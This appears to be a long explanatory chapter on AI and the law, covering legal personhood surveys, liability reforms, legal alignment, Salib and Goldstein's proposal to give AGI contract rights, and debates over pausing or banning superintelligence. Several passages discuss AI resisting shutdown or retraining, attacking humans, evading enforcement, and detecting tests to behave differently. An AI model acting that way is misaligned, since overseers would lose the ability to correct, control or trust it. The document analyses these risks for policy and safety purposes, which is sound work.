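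*What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy?* (Martínez and Tobia, 2023) surveyed 512 American law professors on legal theory, including legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties in one's own name. It asked them which categories include "at least some 'persons'" whose rights, interests or well-being the law should protect. Martínez and Winter asked 1,061 American adults almost the same question.

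| Group | Law professors who said yes | Public who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.5% | 33.4% |
| Animals | 30.5% | 48.1% |
| Corporations | 40.3% | 54.0% |
| Unions | 51.9% | 74.6% |

Martínez and Winter think that lawyers and laypeople understand personhood differently, since the professors gave lower figures for the other groups too. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the public's figure was five times the professors' for AI but only 1.3 to 1.6 times for the other three groups. The professors' question mentioned "artificially intelligent beings", while the public's described AI that can feel, "assuming its existence", so many professors may have been thinking of existing software.

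Corporations can already own property and sue, but only 40% of the professors counted them as persons. Most of the professors were therefore probably considering whose interests deserve protection, not who should be able to sign a contract. The 6.5% figure shows that very few thought AI deserved protection for its own sake, but it doesn't show how many would reject a proposal to let AI trade.

There is even less evidence on timing. The National Law Review's *85 Predictions for AI and the Law in 2026* (2026) asked legal professionals whether AGI, defined as AI that matches or exceeds people's cognitive abilities across any task, would arrive that year. Of the 84 respondents, 77.4% said no and 9.5% (eight people) said yes. A fifth expected AI to replace entry-level lawyers within five years. The respondents came from the editor's network and knew more about AI than most lawyers, and the publication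 warns against treating the results as typical of the profession. The question also covered only 2026, so respondents who expected AGI in 2027 would have given the same answer as those who expected it in 2100.

### Adapting existing law

In 2017 the European Parliament urged the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, under which the most advanced might become "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. The proposal responded to a problem that the 2009 panel's legal subgroup had also discussed. When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the fault may lie with the programmer, the manufacturer, the operator or something the software learned for itself. The victim's family may be unable to prove which, but they could sue the car itself if it were a legal person.

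But the car might own nothing. In a 2017 article, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that personhood could leave victims with nobody to pay them, and a 2018 open letter against "electronic personality" for robots objected that makers could escape liability. Suppose a court awards a family $5 million and the car's only asset is a $50,000 fund. If the manufacturer can blame the car alone, the family never receives the other $4.95 million and the manufacturer has little reason to build a safer car. A legislature could require every such car to carry enough insurance, but it could just as well require the manufacturer to insure it, without creating a new kind of person.

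In *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, makes the fullest recent case for adapting existing law. He argues that most legal systems could grant AI personhood, but that none has to and, for now, none should.

Instrumental reasons for granting personhood concern its usefulness. Companies, for example, are legal persons so that they can own property, make contracts and outlive their founders. Chesterman thinks the comparison with AI fails because a company is a group of people, and a court can trace its decisions to someone. Personhood for AI might instead hide the people responsible. AI also doesn't need personhood to take part in business. Software already makes trades and contracts for people, and laws such as America's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act make these binding on the person or company that uses the software.

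Inherent reasons for granting legal personhood concern moral worth. Slaves and married women gained legal rights because denying them was unjust. Chesterman argues that there is no comparable evidence that AI has a claim to justice. A machine that talks like a person may only be imitating one, and people readily attribute feelings to things with a face or a name. Courts have been slow to extend personhood even to animals. When campaigners sought the release of two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, American courts acknowledged the animals' intelligence but refused because, they reasoned, rights come with duties. Critics replied that infants have rights but no duties.

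As an alternative to legal personhood for AI, Chesterman recommends that developers make their systems' code traceable, accept strict duties of oversight and set money aside for possible harm. A legislature could require these measures now, and they would be worthwhile even if AI never improved again.

The recommendations work less well for superintelligence, the AI that most concerns the people in the earlier surveys. Licences, damages and penalties depend on a state's power to enforce them, and Chesterman accepts that a superintelligence might evade or manipulate anyone who tried. For that case he only outlines options, ranging from a ban to an international charter under which countries would adjust their rules together. One intermediate option would let AI act on people's behalf in areas such as trading or logistics, but never in its own name.

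His standard for inherent personhood is also hard to apply. He would reconsider if a machine could be shown to experience the world and feel obligation, but he says we do not understand consciousness even in ourselves. Without an agreed test, a conscious machine might never meet the standard, and a machine that only imitated consciousness might seem to meet it.

### Making companies pay for catastrophic risk

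Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI in an article due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution, whereas the ordinary rule of negligence makes it pay only if it was careless. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cite Weil's article as one of many proposals to hold people accountable for harm from AI.

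Strict liability helps when nobody can explain why an AI system did what it did, because the victim no longer has to identify a mistake. Punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's losses, could help with a different problem, that no court can collect damages for a catastrophe. Suppose a company releases a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident costing $100 million. The same flaw also has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected costs are:

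Accident: $100 million ÷ 1,000 = $100,000

Disaster: $10 trillion ÷ 1,000,000 = $10 million

The disaster accounts for 99% of the expected harm, but the company can ignore most of it, because it would go bankrupt long before paying $10 trillion and there might be nobody left to sue it. A court could correct this by punishing the company more heavily for the smaller accident. Since that accident happens only once in 1,000 releases, the extra award would have to be $10 million × 1,000 = $10 billion. A company that expected such awards would have a reason to fix the flaw before either event happened.

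The best objection is that a court would have to estimate the probability of disaster (the 1 in 1,000,000), and experts disagree enormously about it. XPT's AI experts, for example, thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as its superforecasters did. Because the award rises in proportion to the probability, a court that relied on the experts would make the company pay about eight times as much as one that relied on the superforecasters. Few companies could pay $10 billion in any case, so the reform might also require compulsory insurance, and insurers would have to estimate the same probability.

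It might also meet resistance from lawyers. In Martínez and Tobia's survey, 82.5% of the professors accepted negligence as the default rule for accidents, and only 22.2% accepted strict liability. But the question was about accidents in general, and a professor could consistently favour negligence for car crashes but strict liability for unusually dangerous activities.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein welcome such rules but think they will fail once AI can operate without human oversight. This criticism applies less to strict liability, because a company can owe damages even for a system that nobody was watching. But liability motivates only the company. If the company takes every precaution and its system still pursues a harmful goal, the threat of a lawsuit will not stop the system. Tort reform is therefore most useful while companies can still control what they build, and it has more time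 to work if human-level AI arrives late.

### Designing AI to obey the law

In a 2025 article, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) discusses the proposal as part of a wider field called legal alignment, whose researchers try to build AI that follows legal rules and principles.

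Noam Kolt, who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, explains the appeal by contrasting two ideas of why people obey the law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone studying the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the penalty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that many people treat legal rules as standards for their own conduct and would follow them even if nobody was watching.

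Penalties such as disabling a system may work badly on AI. Developers might not want to build systems that regulators can disable, a very capable system might prevent anyone from disabling it, and its motives might be so unlike a person's that the threat would have no effect. An AI agent with something like the attitude Hart described, accepting the law as a standard for its own conduct, would obey without the threat. It might also respect a law's purpose as well as its exact words.

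Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents will trade on inside information, write deceptive advertisements or copy protected work without permission. Telling an agent to comply with the relevant law sometimes improves its behaviour. Developers could also give the law more weight in the documents that guide their models. When Kolt was writing, the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour did not include obeying the law among its absolute constraints.

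Human law is hard to apply to AI because many rules refer to human qualities. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done, and most crimes require a guilty mind. Courts could develop equivalents for machines, such as a standard for the "reasonable robot". A simpler approach is for AI to avoid any conduct that would be illegal if a person did it. Recent laws in California and New York similarly describe some of the risks from advanced AI as conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

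The greatest weakness is that an AI system can obey the law and still do harm. Kolt cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines an AI system that knows all the world's financial information and laws and has the goal of "maximum profit legally". It might find loopholes that no person would think of or even notice. Legislators close loopholes after people start using them, and an AI system might find new ones much faster. Billions of agents could also make decisions that are each lawful and harmless but destructive together.

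AI models can often detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so an agent could pass every test and break the law afterwards. One response is to use AI systems to check each other, but this helps only if the checkers are reliable.

O'Keefe's proposal does not depend on human-level AI arriving early, because companies already use AI agents that could commit fraud or infringe copyright. If human-level AI did arrive early, there would be less time to find methods that still work on systems more capable than the people testing them.

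### Giving AI the right to trade

Salib and Goldstein propose a more radical change, giving AGI the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs, all of which companies already have. They want to protect people, and they expect AI to be less likely to attack if it has something to gain from peace. They don't claim that AI is conscious or deserves these rights.

They start from the present law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. Suppose its goals overlap with the developer's by only 40%. The developer will want to shut it down or reprogram it, since a replacement with an 80% overlap would be much more valuable. If the system can plan ahead, it has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals once it is switched off or given different ones. Resistance makes people more determined to shut it down, which gives the system more reason to act first.

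This is the same prisoner's dilemma that competing AI companies face. The table uses the payoffs from that earlier example and adds trade worth 5 to each side. The numbers are invented and don't come from Salib and Goldstein. "Attack" means trying to destroy the other side or permanently remove its power.

| Humans | AI | Payoffs without trade (humans, AI) | Payoffs with trade (humans, AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
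| Keep the peace | Keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 8, 8 |
| Attack | Keeps the peace | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Keep the peace | Attacks | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Attack | Attacks | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without trade, both sides attack and each gets 1, just as the companies both race. Trade raises only the payoff for mutual peace, because neither side can trade with an opponent it has destroyed. With trade, a side that expects the other to keep the peace does better by keeping it too, because it gets 8 instead of the 4 it would get by attacking.

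Salib and Goldstein argue that simpler legal changes would fail. Punishing AI for harming people would do little to deter it, because under the present system AI already expects people to shut it down. If AI had a right not to be shut down, people would lose roughly what AI gained, and AI would have no reason to trust them to honour that right as its abilities grew. A peace treaty between the two sides would also fail, because if one side broke it, nobody would be left to sue.

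Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. For example, people might give AI computing power to use for its own purposes in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Both sides gain from each exchange, and expecting further gains gives them a reason to stay at peace. AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue over certain wrongs so that nobody could force it into a contract with threats. Salib and Goldstein see no need for political rights, such as the vote.

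The table also shows a limit to the argument. Trade makes peace the best outcome for both sides, but it does not rule out war. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since 1 beats 0. Suppose that one side thinks there is a probability p that the other will keep the peace, and that trade is worth T. Keeping the peace is then better if

p × (3 + T) > p × 4 + (1 − p) × 1

which simplifies to p > 1/T. If trade is worth 5, each side needs to be more than 20% confident in the other. If it is worth 2, each needs to be more than 50% confident. Contract rights therefore work only if trade is valuable and the two sides have some trust to begin with, though a record of honoured contracts could build more trust.

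The value of trade depends on whether people will still have anything to sell. Salib and Goldstein address this with the economic idea of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 100 designs or carry out 10 inspections, while a person can produce one design or carry out two inspections. The AI system is better at both, but in the time it takes to do one inspection it could produce 10 designs, while the person could produce only half a design. If the system trades three designs for each inspection, both gain.

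*AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), Salib and Goldstein's summary of their proposal, says the incentives for peace fail only when people have no meaningful comparative advantage left and trade has become impossible. But in the table, they would fail while trade was still possible and profitable if AI became so powerful that a successful attack was worth 9 to it, compared with 8 for peace with trade. Comparative advantage ensures that some exchange would benefit both sides, but the benefit to AI could be smaller than the value of the land, energy and computers it could seize. This is probably the strongest objection, because it applies to the most powerful systems, which are also the most dangerous.

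Kolt also objects that rights could make AI more powerful and so more dangerous. Legal recognition helped companies grow large enough to influence the laws that govern them, sometimes against the public interest, and AI with property and organisations of its own could do the same. Salib and Goldstein take this seriously, but reply that rights also make regulation possible. An AI system that owns property has something to lose, so a fine can deter it. The law could then forbid AI to buy weapons, run influence campaigns or improve its own design, though this depends on the state being able to collect the fines.

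Salib and Goldstein use ESPAI to show that the problem is urgent, but they report it loosely. They say thousands of top AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome from loss of control at about 19%. Only 661 people answered that question, and their median was 10%, so 19% is presumably the mean. They also treat ESPAI's 2047 date for HLMI as a date for AGI, which they define as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. HLMI is a stricter standard, so the same researchers might well have given an earlier date for AGI.

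Their case for acting now depends more than any of the other proposals on human-level AI arriving soon. Giving contract rights to today's AI would add little safety, since today's systems pose no threat comparable to that of human-level AI, and could create the liability problem that Bryson and colleagues described. But if AI that can plan, has its own goals and can resist shutdown is likely within a few years, changing the law only after it exists could be too late.

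### When AI uses, makes and enforces law

Most of these proposals treat AI as something for people to govern. Kolt argues that superintelligent AI agents will also take part in governing, with several roles in the legal system. He defines superintelligence as AI agents that can generally outperform people at cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities, which is closer to what others call AGI than to AI far beyond the best experts.

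AI agents will be subject to law in practice, even without legal personhood, because their conduct will either comply with the law or violate it. Kolt describes a founder who uses AI agents instead of employees to research a market, build a prototype and write a pitch to investors. The agents might break a website's terms of use, copy a patented design or exaggerate the company's prospects.

AI agents will also use the law. To do their work, they may need to buy data, license a patent or sign a confidentiality agreement, and they may want to sue if the other side breaks its promise. They can't currently do this in their own name, but websites already offer to hire people to do physical tasks for AI agents. Agents could therefore get some of the benefits of legal personhood through human helpers before any legislature grants it.

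Finally, AI will help to make and enforce law, and it has already begun to do so. In 2023, a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to use AI to draft national laws. Some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions. Anthropic credits several Claude models with helping to write the constitution that guides Claude.

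Kolt sees several dangers in this. Most agents will probably run on a handful of models, so one model's biases could affect legislation, court decisions and policing at once. AI that helps write the rules for AI could make them lenient. AI could also change rules faster than people can learn them, or set standards of care that no human could meet.

Enforcement could become too thorough as well. The authorities now detect only some offences, which lets people break an unjust law in protest or challenge it in court. If AI detected and punished every minor offence, people might no longer be able to do either. The companies or governments that controlled the AI would also gain enormous power.

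Designing AI to obey the law, as O'Keefe proposes, restrains it only if people decide what the law is. The more of the law AI writes, the more it will be following its own rules. Kolt thinks legal alignment must therefore also protect people's ability to understand the legal system and take part in it.

In *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Joseph Avery (2026) calls accuracy, transparency and accountability the "easy" problems of AI in law, because people can at least imagine how to solve them. The hard problem, which better technology might not solve, is whether law produced by AI can have the same legitimacy as law made by people. A perfectly drafted statute might still lack authority if no one whom voters could remove from office had really decided what it should say.

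One objection to Kolt is that these problems are not entirely new, since companies and governments have long had more knowledge and power than any individual and also influence the laws that apply to them. Kolt acknowledges the comparison but describes the law's record of controlling such organisations as mixed, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. He gives no date for superintelligence, but much of his argument doesn't depend on one, because governments and courts are already using far less capable AI.

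### Which proposals depend on early arrival?

| Proposal | Usefulness before human-level AI exists | Effect of early arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight duties and financial security (Chesterman) | High | States may lose the power to enforce them |
| Strict liability and punitive damages (Weil) | High | Fewer small accidents for courts to punish before a large one |
| AI designed to obey the law (O'Keefe and colleagues) | High, since agents are already in use | Less time to make the methods reliable |
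| Contract, property and tort rights for AI (Salib and Goldstein) | Low, and possibly harmful | Makes the decision urgent |
| Human control over lawmaking and enforcement (Kolt) | High, since governments already use AI | Less time to decide what AI may do |

A legislator can support four of these five without knowing when human-level AI will arrive. Rights for AI are different because granting them too early carries very different risks from granting them too late. If legislators grant them decades too early, companies may use them to avoid liability, and the grant could be hard to reverse, since, as Chesterman observes, the category of legal persons has rarely shrunk. If Salib and Goldstein are right, people and AI may already be in conflict by the time legislators act too late.

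Legislators could prepare without granting AI systems any rights, for instance by deciding how to identify a system that runs as thousands of copies, since a contract needs an identifiable party. Legal scholarship is slow compared with the shortest forecasts. Salib and Goldstein summarised their proposal in September 2024, and the full article appeared in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2026. Weil's article is due in 2027, when the AI Futures Project's forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely. If LEAP's median forecast of 2050 for AGI is more accurate, legislators will have more than two decades to consider both articles.

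## Should the law slow or forbid the building of superintelligence?

In most of their proposed reforms, including strict liability and rights for AI, legal scholars assume that companies will keep building more capable systems. A legislature could instead slow that work or forbid the building of superintelligence. In 2025, signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition. Surveys show how much experts disagree about the pace of AI, but few include questions about a particular law.

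### AI researchers on the pace of progress

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future". On a five-point scale, only 5% chose "much slower", the option closest to a halt, while 30% chose "somewhat slower", 27% "current speed", 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". In total, 35% favoured slower progress and 39% favoured faster progress.

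Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so the usual objection to a slowdown, that rivals would carry on regardless, didn't apply. Fear of losing a race therefore can't explain why 39% preferred faster progress. Some of the 35% who preferred slower progress might still oppose a law that bound only American companies, so the answers are better evidence of respondents' views on a worldwide agreement than on any national law.

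Three years later, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This question concerned only the most advanced systems, whereas the earlier one concerned the pace of the whole field, and the two surveys may have reached very different people, so the results don't establish that researchers have changed their minds. A shift would be unsurprising after the events of 2026, but confirming it would require putting the same question to a similar sample.

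Researchers may also be less certain than such figures imply. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the University College London team as finding "more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology" than public debate suggests.

### Foreign-policy and national security experts

Specialists in government and diplomacy know less about AI but more about whether states could carry out a slowdown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, reports what foreign-policy experts expect by 2035. Only 5% thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI, and more than 80% expected fragmented governance. They considered an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules, and more than 70% said a serious accident was the most likely trigger for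 change. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for the survey.

These are predictions about politics, and someone could support a ban and still believe that no government will pass one. They do suggest that waiting for an accident is a poor plan. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of LEAP's panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause a major harmful event by 2050 and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035. Governments that act only after such an event would probably still be waiting in 2035, years after the AI Futures Project thinks AI could surpass the best human experts.

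About 46% of the foreign-policy experts expected the ability to develop frontier AI to still be limited to a few actors in 2035, while 54% expected it to have spread to dozens of states and other groups. This matters a great deal for enforcement, because a government can inspect a handful of companies with enormous data centres but would struggle to police dozens of developers, many of them abroad.

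*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners and experts, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between 30 April and 15 July. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the United States government. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, supported the project as a partner. It therefore had an interest in the results, but this doesn't show that it influenced them.

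About 63% of respondents thought that "AGI-like" systems would exist by 2032, with superintelligence following about five years later. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say these dates are close to those of professional forecasters. But LEAP's experts gave a median year of 2050 and its superforecasters 2047, using a demanding definition of AGI. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

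Of the respondents who estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe and also gave the highest chance they would accept, 61% gave an estimate at or above their own limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes that limit as the threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The respondents were therefore weighing the danger against the same advantage that opponents of a slowdown want to protect.

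However, "at or above" includes ties. Someone who estimated the risk at 5% and would accept 5% is part of the 61%, although that person might be content with present policy. There could be many ties, because people tend to answer in round numbers. In a similar result, a study of 272 experts described by MIT Sloan put catastrophic risks from AI far above standard limits for tolerable risk. Neither result shows which law the experts would support.

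### The Sanders–Casar bill

Around the start of September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would halt the development of "advanced" AI until a new federal agency existed to set safety rules, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The bill would also permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, described as systems that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down.

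The pause would end when Congress created a regulator, which is much easier to verify than the scientific consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence requires. But creating a regulator doesn't make AI safe. Congress might do it within months, before researchers had solved any of the technical problems. It might also spend years arguing over the regulator's powers while even harmless projects remained paused.

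One advantage of the ban's definition is that, if a system must meet both conditions to be illegal, companies could still build superhuman AI that reliably accepted shutdown. This would give them a reason to work on making AI accept it. But proving that a system reliably accepts shutdown is difficult. A company might learn that its system resists shutdown only after building it, and AI models can often detect when they are being tested. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 26% of respondents thought it difficult or impossible for operators to detect, stop and correct an AI agent that exceeded its limits, and another 48% said that it depended entirely on implementation.

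American voters seem to like the proposal. The polling firm Data for Progress described the bill to more than 1,300 likely voters, and 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, while 25% opposed it. But the question covered the pause and the ban together, so the result doesn't show how many people wanted both. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which suggests that the pause may be more popular than the ban. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

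The strongest argument for a pause is that slower progress should be safer. LEAP's forecasters thought a global catastrophe involving AI would be about five times as likely if AI advances rapidly as if it advances slowly. But a law to slow AI might not reduce the risk that much, because when AI advances slowly, it may be because it has run into a natural obstacle and will never become dangerous. Once a pause ended, the same dangerous technology would still be within reach, so the pause would reduce the risk only if people used the time well.

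A pause also has a cost. Writers from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, point out on the blog Noahpinion that advanced AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. A simple calculation shows how the balance depends on forecasts of harm. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that each year of delay costs six million lives. By the same arithmetic that Gowers used, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves about 82 million. A one-year delay therefore breaks even if it lowers that chance by

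6 million ÷ 82 million ≈ 0.07 percentage points

If the risk is 5%, the ESPAI median, the delay would have to remove only about a seventieth of it to be worthwhile. On LeCun's estimate, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for delay. It also assumes that the delay would postpone the benefits of AI by a year.

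Forecasts of timing matter just as much to an immediate pause. If AGI is 25 years away, halting development now would sacrifice useful medicine and software long before anyone could build a superintelligence. The permanent ban depends less on the date, since it restricts nobody until someone can build what it forbids.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project instead proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, because the group thinks people can't prevent it but can slow it enough for the world to prepare. By the group's own forecasts, that would delay it by perhaps a decade. LEAP's medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and superintelligence would presumably come later still. If those figures are right, a rule against superintelligence before 2040 would most likely forbid something nobody could have built by then anyway, although enforcing it might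 still slow other research.

### Limits that depend on what AI can do

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

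The proposal followed months of similar remarks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach at Hugging Face in July led OpenAI to pause its model training. Altman said afterwards that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had called the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

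Limits of this kind depend much less on forecasts of timing than a pause does. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 gives up little by accepting a limit that no company will reach for decades, while someone who expects it in 2027 gets protection when it is needed. Their weakness is that somebody has to measure AI's ability. Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is

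(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. If it gives each one 1/4, its perplexity is 4. Lower scores are better, so a limit would set a minimum score, and companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going below it.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on this measure and offered to work with OpenAI. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. Two models can predict text equally well even though one has had far more of this training and is much better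 at mathematics or programming. A company at the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its AI more capable without breaking the rule.

These are serious objections to the measure, but not to the idea of a limit. METR's time horizon is closer to what people fear, because it is based on work that AI can complete. But it would be awkward as a legal standard because the estimates are so uncertain. Regulators would probably need several measures, so that a company couldn't satisfy them all by changing how it trains its models.

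Someone must also decide when safeguards are adequate. If the companies decide for themselves, competition will tempt them to accept weak ones. An outside regulator might never be satisfied. In the 2023 ESPAI, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical advanced systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. If developers needed that kind of understanding to pass a limit, most of these researchers would expect the limit to hold for years.

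*Pacing the Frontier* asks for a more modest step, which is to prepare for a slowdown without ordering one. The Institute for Progress breaks its case into three claims: companies are close to automating AI research, doing so would be very risky, and the ability to slow down is a good way to reduce that risk. There is some evidence for the first claim. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor.

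Preparation can be worthwhile even if that chance is much lower, because the tools require far less sacrifice than a slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) suspects that many opponents expect less from AI. He thinks the "fast" progress they want to protect is fast by historical standards but much slower than the progress that worries the signatories.

### Would a slowdown help China or the leading companies?

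Opponents in Washington usually object that all these measures would let China take the lead. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a study of voters' opinions by the AI Policy Institute, summarises the opponents' view that premature rules would sacrifice AI's benefits and give up strategic ground to China. Supporters of regulation reply that models already deceive evaluators and resist shutdown in controlled tests, and that nobody yet knows how to control more powerful systems.

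How much a slowdown would help China depends on whether China also slows down, and on how far behind it is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) explores this with a mathematical model of a leader and a follower. The table shows the model's probability of a global catastrophe under two assumptions about how long the "takeoff", the rapid rise in AI ability, would last at full speed.

| Course of action | Takeoff lasts 18 months | Takeoff lasts 36 months |
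|---|---|---|
| Both sides race | 80% | 87% |
| The leader pauses alone at the best time and works on safety | 29% | 49% |
| Both sides pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both sides pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

In this model, the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The objection about China is therefore strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but weaker against a pause shorter than the US lead. A joint pause works much better, though it becomes more fragile with time. After both sides have complied for two years, the follower would need less than six months to catch up instead of 12, so the leader would have less time to respond to cheating.

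The size of these benefits depends on the model's very pessimistic assumption that racing leads to catastrophe at least 80% of the time. Even Irving, one of the most worried experts, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. If the risk from racing were 5% and a two-year joint pause reduced it in the same proportion as in the 18-month case, the risk would fall to about 0.4%. That would still be a large gain, but a government that thought China was likely to cheat might no longer consider a pause worth the danger.

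The strength of this argument depends on how soon superintelligence will arrive. Losing a year of progress will hardly decide who builds it if it is decades away, but could be decisive if it is one or two years away. The shorter timeline would also leave very little time to make the technology safe, so people who oppose a slowdown because the race is nearly over need a further reason to believe that the winner could control what it had built.

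Critics also worry that regulation would entrench the companies that are already ahead. Almost 70% of the experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations expected AI laboratories to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. Their main concerns included regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials who oversee them. OpenAI could afford expensive safety tests more easily than a new company could. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products might break competition law unless a government approved it.

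A limit on AI ability could instead weaken the leading companies' advantage, because it would stop them while others caught up. Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends more on who writes the tests and who pays for them than on when superintelligence arrives. Mowshowitz accepts that any such system would give some people power over the direction of AI, and thinks this is a reason to design it carefully.

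An international agreement would best answer the objection about China, but even its supporters doubt they can get one. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace but questioned whether countries could agree on it, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said that slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

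Countries would also have to agree in advance on what would allow development to continue. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests first surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they see and which methods might deal with each. It predicts that the answers would contradict each other and show no clear majority at first, but might reveal unexpected agreement between the two countries.
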